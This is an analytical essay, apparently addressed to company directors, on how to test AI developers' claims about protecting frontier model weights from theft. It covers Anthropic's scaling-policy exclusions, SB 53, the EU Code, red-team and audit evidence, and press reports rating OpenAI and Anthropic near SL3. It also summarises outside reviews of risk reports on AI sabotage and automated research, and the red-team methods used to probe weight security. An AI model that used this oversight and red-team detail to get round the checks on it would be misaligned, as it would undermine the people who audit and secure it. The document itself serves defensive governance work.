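Critics have objected mainly to the loss of rules fixed in advance. The newsletter writer thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argues that the original idea was for companies to agree beforehand on what they would do if certain things happened. thezvi now expects any frontier company whose model technically crosses a threshold, but seems harmless, to change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. thezvi thinks companies should sometimes relax their rules, but should require much stronger reasons than they do now, particularly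 when a company is about to need the change.

Alongside the criticism, thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* welcomed the reference to SL4 and the recommendation that companies guard against insiders, including the chief executive.

Anthropic is probably right that a promise it would break under pressure is worth little, and an honest statement of what it can't promise gives directors better information. The difficulty is that, for now, Anthropic itself judges the argument that has replaced the list. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on each risk report. Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it would like outside bodies to set the standard eventually.

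Anthropic's board receives the report after it has been approved. The directors' explicit approval is needed only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. A director who wants to question the protection of the weights before the decision will therefore have to ask to see the report earlier.

### One passage, read closely

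Anthropic's February 2026 risk report restates in a few lines what ASL-3 covers. A director would need to clarify almost every phrase with management.

In May 2025 Anthropic said that it must implement measures that made it highly protected. By February 2026 it said only that its safeguards "aim to be" highly protective. The later wording is harder to hold a company to, because a company can keep aiming for a level of protection it never reaches.

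Most attackers are amateurs and lone professionals, so a company could stop "most attackers" and still lose its weights to every competent criminal group. Anthropic clearly means more than that by the phrase, since it names cybercriminals and corporate spies elsewhere in its report. Naming the strongest attacker the company expects to stop would be clearer.

Anthropic excludes from its security claim state programmes that "specifically target us", and gives new attack chains and the recruitment of insiders as examples. It's unclear whether the exclusion applies when a state targets the company with ordinary methods, such as fake login pages. This passage excludes every targeted programme, but a later one excludes state attackers "with capabilities like novel zero-day attack chains", which might leave state attackers without such capabilities in scope.

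In 2025 Anthropic explicitly promised protection against untargeted state campaigns. Its February 2026 text does not mention them as either covered or excluded, and describes the programme as protection against "most non-state attackers". The controls that stop criminals probably stop these campaigns too, so the omission may make no practical difference, but an Anthropic director can ask whether it was deliberate.

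Anthropic's promise excludes **"a small number (~10)"** of non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can develop new attacks using zero-days. Anthropic does not name these groups or explain the estimate, which has not changed since May 2025, although AI has become much better at finding zero-days since then. If thirty groups now fit the description, it's unclear whether the promise excludes all of them or only ten. The promise still covers protection against criminals who can build such attacks with AI but lack state-level resources or backing, so it is harder to keep than it was in 2025.

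**Insiders with "persistent access".** In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding plan to replace persistent, high-privilege access to the weights with temporary permission. Its 2026 definition of a sophisticated insider still includes people with persistent access. The definition may just be cautious, or some people may have kept that access. Management can settle this by stating how many people still have it.

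Anthropic has also changed its reason for the exclusions. In 2025 it left out the strongest outside attackers because it expected testing to confirm that its models would not meaningfully increase those attackers' ability to do harm. In February 2026 it said that defending against states and sophisticated insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The earlier reason implies that the board has nothing to fix, but the later one implies a gap that money and time could narrow, so directors can ask what narrowing it would cost.

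### What changed in August

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web. ai.rud.is reports that the exclusions and controls stayed the same, but the company added that models were improving faster than defences, so attackers would become harder to stop.

In February, Anthropic removed an appendix just before the section on weight security but marked a redaction on only one of the ten controls, compared with six in August. The difference could mean that the controls had got worse, or that Anthropic had described their weaknesses more frankly in the private version. The second explanation would be good news for its directors, who can find out which is right by comparing the two unredacted reports.

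Few outsiders can do the same. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the report's redactions prevent readers from judging its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, can also request a review, but thezvi notes that it did not for the August report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a version of the February report with five passages that the public could not read, but it assessed the risks of automated research, not the protection of the weights.

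### Which models the promise covers

Anthropic does not apply ASL-3 to all of its models. In February, ASL-3 did not cover Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller commercial model. Leaving a model out is reasonable if it can do little harm, but a director who is told "our weights are under ASL-3" should ask which models that includes.

The triggers for stronger protection also leave out a model's hacking ability. The 2025 policy listed advanced cyber operations as an ability to keep assessing, and version 3 has no threshold for it. Yet ai.rud.is found that hacking was the biggest driver of change in the August report, and Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5 model from general release because of its hacking ability. That ability is also a good reason to steal a model, so an Anthropic model could become far more attractive to thieves without crossing any threshold at which the company recommends SL4.

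Anthropic has also revised both thresholds linked to SL4. In May 2026 it narrowed the threshold for new weapons to models that can stand in for scarce human experts. In July it clarified the threshold for automated research. AI progress at a constant overall rate would not count as crossing it, even if Anthropic estimated that progress would have been dramatically slower without AI's help. The company argues that such a trend might continue, and that the threshold is intended for runaway acceleration.

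There may be good reasons for both changes. But Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy, so whenever a threshold changes, the directors can ask whether any existing model, released or not, would have crossed it under the old wording.

### "Aligned with", roadmap goals and redactions

In February, Anthropic wrote that it had "attempted to broadly align" its programme with established security standards, some of which it holds certificates for. "Attempted", "broadly" and "align" each weaken the claim. A company that has implemented half of a standard's measures could honestly say the same. When management says the company is "aligned with" a RAND level or any other standard, the board can ask for a list of the missing measures.

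Some hedging about the future is necessary, because nobody can guarantee that a defence will hold. A careful CISO will say, for example, that a criminal group would probably fail to steal the weights. Hedging about what the company has already done is much harder to excuse, because it is a matter of fact whether management has installed a control on all the relevant machines.

Directors need to read security goals with similar care. Anthropic publishes its plans for better protection in a roadmap and describes them as public goals, not hard commitments. It says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't meet it. In April 2026, Anthropic marked a security goal complete after choosing two ambitious research projects and starting work on them. The goal required no more than that, but starting the research does not protect any weights yet.

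Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that the company completed a goal called "World-class internal red-teaming" in October, almost three months early. That red team looks for ways to misuse the models. A director who saw the title on a progress chart could easily assume that someone had tried to steal the weights. For each completed goal, the board should ask which attack is now harder.

Redactions are sometimes justified, because a public list of weak controls would help attackers choose where to start. Anthropic allows itself to redact material for legal reasons, for public safety, for privacy and to protect intellectual property. It has to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly. It also shares the full report with at least 200 employees. In July it decided that sending the report to all regular staff was too risky for a growing company.

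The intellectual property exception is broad enough that a company could use it to redact something merely embarrassing. Directors have the full text, so for each redaction about weight security, they can ask whether the missing words would change an informed reader's view of the company's conclusion.

### A study that scored the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the frameworks would have scored 52%. Hardly any company had stated in numbers how much risk it would accept, or said which model abilities would make it pause development.

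These scores measure documents, so a director can't use them to judge how hard the weights are to steal. A company with excellent security and a short framework would score badly. The study also covers all of risk management, of which weight security is a small part, and it predates Anthropic's rewrite. The most useful finding for a board is probably the 52%, because it means each company could improve its framework a good deal just by copying what its competitors have already published.

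### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, its approach to using cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

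The law does not set a security level or name an attacker that the company must be able to stop, so a company could comply by adopting a modest framework and following it. But the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how the company is managing catastrophic risk or complying with its framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Directors therefore have a reason to check the wording of security claims before the company publishes them.

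Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the nature of the redactions and the reasons for them as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

Under SB 53, a company must report the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. A foreign intelligence service could copy a frontier model and use it secretly for years without the company having to report the theft. Anthropic has proposed legislation that would remove this condition. Boards can already require management to tell them immediately about any suspected theft.

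Anthropic (2026) lists a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties alongside its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. Directors should know which document contains the legally binding promises about the weights, and whether the two documents differ.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. A company that declines must still comply with the Act and show its compliance some other way.

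The Code is more specific than SB 53 about weight security. A company that signs the safety and security chapter agrees to set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers it expects, given what its models can do. The company must then put suitable protections in place. The Code lists measures such as a secure register of every device and location that holds the weights, and the company may replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective.

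A board most needs to know which attackers the security goal covers, and directors of a signatory company can ask to see the goal's exact text. Anthropic's directors could compare that text with the company's exclusion of sophisticated insiders. Anthropic does promise protection against employees who have no access to the weights, but its lawyers would need to judge whether that is enough for a goal that must cover insider threats.

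Signatories give their full frameworks to the EU's AI Office. They only have to publish summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the most serious risks, so the public may never see the security goal. Signatories must also report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including exfiltration of the weights, generally within five days of learning of them. This deadline applies even if no one was hurt, so a company could have to report a theft to the EU that it need not report in California.

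## Evidence a director can use to test a claim

A precisely worded security claim can still be wrong, so a director also has to judge the evidence behind it. Management can usually produce plenty of evidence that the company has security measures, but evidence that a particular attacker would fail to steal the weights is scarcer. The table ranks eight kinds of evidence by how strongly a good result suggests that an attacker would fail, starting with the weakest. The costs are rough estimates, and large companies pay more.

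| Evidence | Who produces it | Rough cost | What a good result shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written policies | The company | Staff time | What management intends | Staff may not follow them |
| Certifications | Accounting firms and certification bodies | Tens of thousands of dollars, sometimes more | Ordinary controls exist in the systems examined | The training clusters may not be among those systems |
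| Review without inside access | Researchers and journalists | Little or nothing to the company | Outsiders found no obvious gap | Reviewers cannot see most controls |
| Bug bounty | Independent hackers | From a few hundred dollars to over a million per flaw | The company has heard about flaws that participants found and reported | Few reports may mean that few people looked |
| Penetration test | A specialist firm | Tens of thousands of dollars | Testers found no serious flaw in named systems within a few weeks | The company picks the systems |
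| Control measurements | The company's security team | Staff time and software | A control works on a known share of machines | The team may have missed some machines |
| Review with inside access | Independent auditors | $300,000 to over $1 million | The company's practice matches its documents where the auditors looked | The auditors may have looked at the wrong part |
| Red-team operation with a named goal | Elite testers | Hundreds of thousands of dollars or more | Skilled people tried to take the weights and failed | The rules may have ruled out the easiest route |

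The order applies only to good results, because a bad result is strong evidence whatever its source. If a tester on a two-week contract copies the weights, the company's claim is false, however many certificates the company holds.

### Policies and certificates

A policy is evidence of what management wants staff to do, but companies are poor judges of whether staff do it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of seven sets of American security rules, reports that the US Department of Defense had let contractors vouch for their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found contractors without basic protections such as a second proof of identity at login.

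Technology companies cite the SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certificates most often. SOC 2 is an accounting firm's report on a company's controls. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certification body checks that the company assesses its risks, chooses controls to deal with them and keeps reviewing the results. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

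Either certificate is decent evidence that a company does routine security tasks properly, such as closing the accounts of people who leave, but neither was designed to show that a criminal syndicate would fail to steal a particular file. The company also decides which systems the auditor examines. A SOC 2 report on the service that customers use may leave out the training clusters or the cloud provider's controls. Directors should read the full report, especially the description of the system and the list of tests that failed.

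General standards also omit some of the measures that protect weights. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures that RAND lists for SL2 to SL4 with five sets of security guidance, including the catalogue of controls that accompanies ISO 27001. They found no formal standard for several measures in areas such as limiting model output and monitoring how people and programs use the weights. A company could pass an ISO 27001 audit without anyone checking those measures.

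Certificates can be wrong even about what they cover. In the payment card industry, some scanning tools that assessors relied on did not consistently detect known flaws, so some businesses received certificates despite serious weaknesses.

### Measurements, bug bounties and penetration tests

A control measurement shows how well a control is working, such as the percentage of weight-holding servers that can run only approved programs. It ranks above a certificate because it can cover every machine and be up to date. But if management reports 98%, a director should ask how many servers there are. If there are 2,000, then 40 are unprotected, and a thief would need to break into only one of them to steal the weights.

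The figure also depends on the company's list of servers, so a forgotten test cluster won't lower it. An internal auditor can check the list by picking some machines from the purchasing records and seeing whether the security team knows about them.

In a bug bounty, a company invites outside hackers to look for flaws and pays only for the flaws they report. This attracts people with many different skills. However, participants mostly test what they can reach from the internet, and the rules normally forbid tricking employees or entering buildings. A year with few reports may mean that the systems are sound or that the rewards are too small to interest good hackers. The bounty may also have nothing to do with theft of model weights. For example, Anthropic mentions bug bounties in its February 2026 risk report as a way of testing the filters that block dangerous questions.

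Penetration testers spend a few weeks looking for flaws in systems that the company names. Management can get a clean report by naming only well-maintained systems, and may do so unintentionally because those are the ones ready for a test. A director can ask which systems the testers were not allowed to touch, and whether any of those systems hold weights.

### Red-team operations with a named goal

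In a red-team operation, the company gives the testers a goal instead of a list of systems to test. For model weights, the obvious goal is to take a complete copy of the company's best model. To avoid a real leak, the company can store a dummy file of the same size beside the weights, guard it in the same way and ask the testers to take that instead.

The testers choose their own route. They might combine a stolen login, a forgotten server and a loosely written approval rule, none of which would look serious on its own in a penetration test. Only a few people in the company know about the operation, so it also tests whether the security team would notice a real thief.

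The value of the result depends on the rules the testers worked under. Testers who are barred from phoning employees or touching a cloud partner's systems are easier to stop than criminals, who would do both. If the security team knew the test dates in advance, the results are little evidence that it would detect a real attack. A director should also check that the operation was about theft, since Anthropic's completed red-teaming goal was about misuse.

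There is no agreed standard for a top-class test operation against an AI company. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked writing one as the second most cost-effective thing the field could do. Three of the paper's authors disclose that they work for Irregular, a firm that sells such tests, so they have an interest in that result. The standard is still missing, though, and until someone writes it, a director has to read the terms of each operation.

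### Who can imitate a state attacker

A good commercial red team can imitate a criminal group fairly well, because it can hire similar people and use similar tools. It imitates an intelligence service much less well. Commercial operations typically last two to three months, according to Mitch and colleagues, while RAND's OC4 attackers have 100 people and a year. Those attackers can also intercept communications and blackmail employees, which a private firm cannot legally do. Much of what is known about foreign services' methods is also classified.

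Government red teams can make up part of the difference. In the United States, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the armed services all have them. Some use classified intelligence to copy the methods of Chinese and Russian operations. They can also spend longer on a test. CISA's team once spent eight months on a single federal agency. Government teams already test defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure for free, and Mitch and colleagues recommend offering the same service to AI companies.

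A board should not count on getting this help quickly. The teams are short of staff, and CISA's team lost people in 2025. Companies may also hesitate to show their weaknesses to a government that could later regulate them. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with joint exercises, in which the government's testers work openly with the company's defenders. These exercises teach the defenders a lot, but they can't show whether the defenders would notice an attack without being told about it.

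A company can partly test its defences against a state without the government's help by giving commercial testers access that a state would spend years acquiring, such as an administrator's account, a supplier's login or a job on the research team. The testers then see whether the remaining defences hold. This does not test how hard it would be to get that access, but that matters less at SL3 and above, where the company is supposed to assume that an attacker already has it. No legitimate test can include real blackmail, so even a government team could not test the whole threat from states.

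### What a run of failed attacks proves

Suppose that ten red-team operations all fail. The company may be very secure, or the testers may have been unlucky. If each operation has the same chance *q* of success, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of *q* that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − *q*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, so *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

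If ten attempts all fail, a director can be fairly confident that the true success rate is no more than 26%, because at any higher rate ten failures in a row would happen less than one time in twenty. The rate could still easily be 15%.

The last column of the table gives the corresponding bound for an attacker who makes five attempts and needs only one to succeed.

| Test attempts, all failed | Upper bound for one attack | Upper bound for five attacks |
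|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 3 | 63% | 99% |
| 10 | 26% | 78% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 39% |
| 59 | 5% | 22% |
| 299 | 1% | 5% |

At an assumed $300,000 each, 30 operations would cost $9 million and would still not rule out a success rate high enough for a persistent attacker to accept.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and made against the same defences. Thirty deceptive emails sent by one team in a single campaign are closer to one attempt than thirty, because they all reflect the same skills and blind spots. Attempts that failed before a major change to the network are evidence about the old network's defences.

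The bound holds only for attackers like the testers. Thirty failed attempts by a commercial team provide useful evidence about criminals but almost no evidence about a foreign intelligence service, which may use methods the team has never seen.

If one operation in ten succeeds rather than none, the upper bound rises from 26% to 39%. When the company repairs the flaw, the count starts again because the earlier attempts tested a weaker system.

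A board is unlikely to pay for enough test operations to show, by counting successes, that the success rate is low. It will learn more from how far the testers got and what stopped them. A failed attempt is more reassuring if the testers gave up without getting into the network than if they got in and ran out of time while looking for the right folder.

Counting results works better for small tests that are easy to repeat. For example, the company can stage 30 unauthorised transfers at random times. If the monitoring system catches all of them, its chance of missing a transfer of that kind is probably below 9.5%.

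### Reviews from outside and from inside

A reviewer without inside access has to work from published documents, interviews and whatever is visible online. For example, ailabwatch found gaps in companies' security promises by reading their policies. Such a review can show that a promise is missing, but not whether a control works.

The company can also dismiss an unwelcome result. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded to the recent assessments that put it at or just below SL3 by saying that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection, but a company that raises it can give a reviewer that access.

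METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports using non-public material. In a pilot, METR (2025) checked what Anthropic had redacted and found the redactions justified on balance. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. These reviews don't assess protection against theft, but they illustrate well what access to non-public material adds.

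The clearest case is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and reported that none of them believed it met the threshold.

METR obtained the survey questions and asked Anthropic about the answers. The lowest probability employees could choose was "less than 50%", which covers everything from impossible to nearly even odds. Five employees first chose a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them individually to clarify what they meant. One of the five never directly answered the question, so it was wrong to say that no participant thought the model met the threshold. An outsider with only the public report could not have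 discovered this.

METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but thought the report's evidence was not enough to establish it. METR was persuaded partly by its own tests and partly by the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. If management told its board only that METR had agreed, directors would not learn that the company's argument was weak. A director should ask any reviewer both whether the claim is true and whether the company's evidence supports it.

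METR mostly judged evidence that Anthropic had chosen to provide, and it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact sensitive information. It could also veto publication, because the process was still a pilot. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR wants to end the veto in future. While companies have such a veto, a lack of damning reviews is weak evidence that there are no serious problems. A board can avoid this by having reviewers send their full text directly to the directors, whatever the company later publishes.

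METR's work took about seven weeks. It covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so its conclusion did not apply to the stronger Mythos Preview.

### How deep a review should go

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, AAL-1 to AAL-4. The levels measure how far readers can rely on an audit, not how secure the company is, so a thorough audit could conclude with high assurance that the company's security is very poor.

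| Level | Time | Rough cost | What auditors can find | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Glaring gaps between policies and other documents | Differences between documents and practice; any concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Negligence, selective reporting and failures of basic controls | Problems in systems they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
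| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues consider METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage one of the first audits at AAL-1. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies and thought in January 2026 that the two higher levels were not yet feasible. They acknowledge that the cost estimates are very uncertain.

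An AAL-1 audit is too shallow to test a claim about weight theft. The board needs to know whether staff follow the rules, and AAL-1 auditors largely take the company's word for what it does. AAL-2 auditors sample records and interview staff in several departments. An AAL-2 audit would cost about $1 million, well under 1% of the cost of developing a leading model.

Even an accurate audit can mislead a board. An auditor may examine the flagship product and never hear about an internal model with fewer protections. The public service may have excellent security while the training clusters are exposed. Or the company may change its settings the week after the auditors leave. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors list the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding when an assumption no longer holds. At each meeting, a director can ask whether any of those assumptions has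 changed.

Whoever chooses and pays the auditor can influence the result, even unintentionally. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties and imposing waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. The board can also appoint the auditor and agree the scope without involving the CISO, whose work the audit examines.

### RAND's options for regular outside checking

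A one-off audit happens only if the company arranges it. Mitch and colleagues describe three hypothetical systems that would make checks routine, and a fourth option that relies on voluntary cooperation.

| Option | Who would check | Security expected | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law enforced by a federal agency | Government inspectors, with tests by NSA or CISA | About SL3 as a baseline, rising towards SL4 | High cost to companies; officials may lack expertise |
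| Condition for selling to the government | Accredited outside assessors | SL1–3, SL4 or SL5, depending on the government's use | Covers only companies that want the contracts |
| Industry certification | Auditors accredited by an industry body | Standards set by the members, perhaps using RAND's lists | Members may set easy standards |
| Self-regulation with government help | Whoever the company invites | Whatever the company chooses | Uneven results |

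Mitch and colleagues expect the legal option to achieve the most security, since companies could not opt out. That is plausible, but they found too little public data on the seven existing systems to say which work best. They also spoke to relatively few current employees of AI companies.

The lowest tier of the government sales option covers SL1 to SL3, so a company in that tier could truthfully advertise federal authorisation without showing that it could stop a criminal syndicate. If a system like this comes into force, directors should ask which tier the company is in.

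*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would place independent examiners inside AI companies, as the government does with large banks and nuclear plants. Permanent examiners could notice more easily than visiting auditors when a finding is out of date. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen public institutions so that these institutions can support independent assessments.

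A board can already hire outside assessors to check the company against RAND's list, ask the government for a test, and require quarterly figures on how long the company takes to detect and respond to intruders. Mitch and colleagues would make such figures compulsory under the legal option.

### Questioning a claim of SL3

Suppose an AI company's management tells its board, "We are at SL3." The claim should mean that a criminal syndicate or a dishonest employee would probably fail to steal the weights. A director can test it by asking five questions.

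| Question | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope:** What does the claim cover? | "Our production environment." | "Our two best models. Fourteen places hold complete copies, and we have assessed eleven. The other three are two research clusters and a partner's site that opened in September." |
| **Exceptions:** Where do the rules not apply? | "There are a few exceptions, and the CISO has approved them all." | "We have 23 exceptions. Six let someone open the weights without a second person's approval, and two of those six should have ended by now." |
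| **Test results:** Who has tried to steal the weights? | "An outside firm tested us in the spring and found no critical issues." | "Outside teams have tried four times to take a dummy file. They failed from the internet and from a contractor's laptop. In April, using a researcher's account, they took it from a research cluster. We closed that route in June, and a repeat attempt in September failed." |
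| **Time to detection:** How long were the testers inside before anyone noticed? | "We monitor around the clock and respond to alerts within 15 minutes." | "Four days, eleven days, not at all, and three days. The smallest copy worth stealing would take five days to leave our network." |
| **Overdue repairs:** What has the company failed to fix on time? | "We are working through the findings in order of risk." | "Seven of 31 findings are overdue, and two of them would help someone reach the weights. One is 140 days late because the repair would interrupt a training run, and the head of research refused." |

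Every weak answer could be true. The strong answers contain much worse news, but they give the board something to check. Directors who punish management for strong answers will probably hear weak ones next time.

The answer on scope already shows that the claim is too broad, because nobody has assessed three of the places a thief could target. The term "production environment" might leave out the same three places, but the director could not tell.

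The six exceptions to two-person approval matter more than the other 17 because they could let a dishonest employee act alone. The director can ask how many people each one covers. An exception for one engineer during an emergency is a small problem, but one for a whole research team may make the rule ineffective.

In the weak answer about tests, "no critical issues" leaves out what the testers were trying to do and who decided what was critical. The strong answer shows that the company was not at SL3 in April, since someone with an ordinary researcher's account could take the file. It also shows why scope matters, because the theft was from a kind of place that management had left out of its assessment.

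The testers have made only one attempt since the repair, in September, and it failed. By the formula above, a single failure gives an upper bound of 95% on the chance that an attempt succeeds, so the statistics hardly help. The director should ask the testers what stopped them. If it was the new barrier, the repair probably works, but if they ran out of time, the company needs another test.

A 15-minute response time is measured from when an alert appears, so it leaves out any intruder who never triggers one. For example, Anthropic's 90-minute response to its contractor incident did not include the weeks before the outside tip. In the imaginary company, a theft would take five days, and the security team noticed the testers within that time in only two of four attempts, so either the egress limit is too high or detection is too slow.

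Mitch and colleagues suggest repairing critical security failures within 30 days and moderate ones within 90. A repair that is 140 days late is well outside both deadlines. The reason for the delay is more worrying than its length, because it means the head of research can overrule the security team without the board hearing about it.

All of these answers still come from management. The director should read the testers' report and speak to the testers without management present, then compare the number of exceptions with the records in the access system. If the answers hold up, management should withdraw "We are at SL3" and give the board a statement it can support:

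> We have put RAND's SL3 measures in place at eleven of the fourteen places that hold our two best models, with 23 exceptions. Outside testers tried to steal a dummy file, and failed when they started from the internet or from a contractor's laptop. They succeeded with a researcher's account in April, but failed with one in September, after we repaired the flaw. We do not yet claim that we could stop a dishonest employee, and we make no claim about the other three places.

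## What reviews and incidents show about achieved security

Companies seldom publish detailed accounts of their security, so outsiders have to judge it from reviews, leaks and accidents. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. According to Faisal, two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

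### At SL3 or just below it

Other outlets repeated the rating with small differences, and "at or just below" level three is the best-supported version. EconoTimes also used that wording, and ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) has the same in Hebrew. *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic* (Zougkalas, 2026) has it in Greek and also credits two sources. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) differs from the others. Its main text has "at or below", which could mean any level from one to three, and its summary has only "below".

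Brianna Rosen, who once worked at the White House National Security Council and has since studied how both companies protect themselves, gives the lower estimate. She told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", a level well below what a company needs against a state like China.

Whether a company is at SL3 or just below it matters because only a company at SL3 can claim that it would probably stop a criminal syndicate or a dishonest employee. Having nearly all the listed measures isn't enough, because a thief needs only one way in. Several outlets reassured readers that the two companies could keep criminals out, but that follows only if they are at SL3. According to all the accounts, neither company can reliably stop a capable state.

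A single rating for a whole company also hides differences between its models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that companies keep internal models that may be more dangerous than anything they sell, such as versions without safeguards built for safety tests. Someone who stole one of those would not have to train it to stop refusing harmful requests. If management accepts the rating, a director can ask whether it holds for the least protected of these models.

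### What Anthropic's reply establishes

Anthropic disputed the findings, saying that RAND had no access to its internal systems. That makes the rating less certain, but it doesn't show that the rating is too low. Reviewers without access may be too harsh because they miss controls that the company keeps secret, or too generous because they miss forgotten copies, exceptions to the rules and controls that don't work. In August, for example, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of its ten main controls, so anyone who relied on the public text would probably give those six too much credit.

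Anthropic's own statements lead to nearly the same rating. Faisal notes that Anthropic's August risk report excluded sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new attack chains from its scope, and said that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, was secure enough against them. Because SL3 covers such insiders, this exclusion alone means Anthropic cannot claim to meet SL3 in full, regardless of what RAND's reviewers could see.

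The part about other developers is weaker evidence, because Anthropic can't inspect its rivals' systems and its own gap looks more acceptable if everyone has one. OpenAI's rating is also harder to check, because its 2025 framework did not name any class of attacker that its controls should stop.

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, saw a mismatch between what the companies say about the dangers of AI and what they spend on security. She told the newspaper that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A board can test this judgement about effort by comparing growth in the security budget with growth in spending on computing power.

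The reviews appeared in the same week as a separate US government warning about encryption. AI companies had made mathematical discoveries that could weaken some existing encryption. Mehta describes these as software that can break certain standards, while ynet reports that the authorities saw no immediate or widespread threat. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that the two companies restricted access to the research and brought forward a security upgrade that had been several years away.

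That upgrade replaces encryption methods that future computers may be able to break. It does little to protect against a dishonest employee or a badly configured server, so directors should not count it as progress towards SL3. The discoveries are also worth stealing, and a rating for weight security does not cover them.

### Earlier assessments

Outsiders have been reaching similar conclusions for at least two years. In June 2024, The Washington Times (2024) reported on research by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies. Its researchers had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies, and described some of the leading labs' protection against espionage as pitiful. A former member of Anthropic's security team argued in a talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that companies were not on course to withstand attacks by states,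 but thought the problem could be solved with a lot of work.

These accounts have an advantage over the December reviews because people who had worked inside the companies contributed to them. But the accounts are old. Anthropic reported more than 100 new controls in 2025 alone, so a description from 2024 may no longer be accurate.

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* tests the company against its own promise. The policy then in force promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. The post argues that this has to include such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, so Anthropic had promised to protect its weights from the companies whose data centres run its models.

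The argument is strong as a reading of the policy, which made no exception for partners. It is weaker as evidence about security, since it concerns what a cloud company could do, not what any has done. A cloud provider also has a reason not to steal from a customer, because it would lose a lot of business if caught, but a security level is supposed to measure whether an attempt would fail.

The mid-2026 assessment in *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the companies broadly at SL3 but found that some of Anthropic's controls went further. Anthropic allows only approved programs to run, which is an SL4 measure. Its limits on outgoing data resemble another SL4 measure, but Anthropic enforces them in the network, while SL4 requires hardware enforcement. A company can therefore meet parts of SL4 and still fall short of SL3 elsewhere.

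Agreement among the four assessments is less convincing if they draw on the same evidence. The mid-2026 article relies partly on Anthropic's published risk report, and any reviewer without access to the company has to rely on similar material. The assessments also used different methods, so readers can't compare them to tell whether security has improved or worsened since 2024.

### Break-ins and exposures

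Incidents are a useful check on these ratings because they show what happened to real systems. But they are a biased sample, since the public hears only about those that somebody noticed and disclosed.

| Incident | What was exposed | How it came to light | Danger to weights |
|---|---|---|---|
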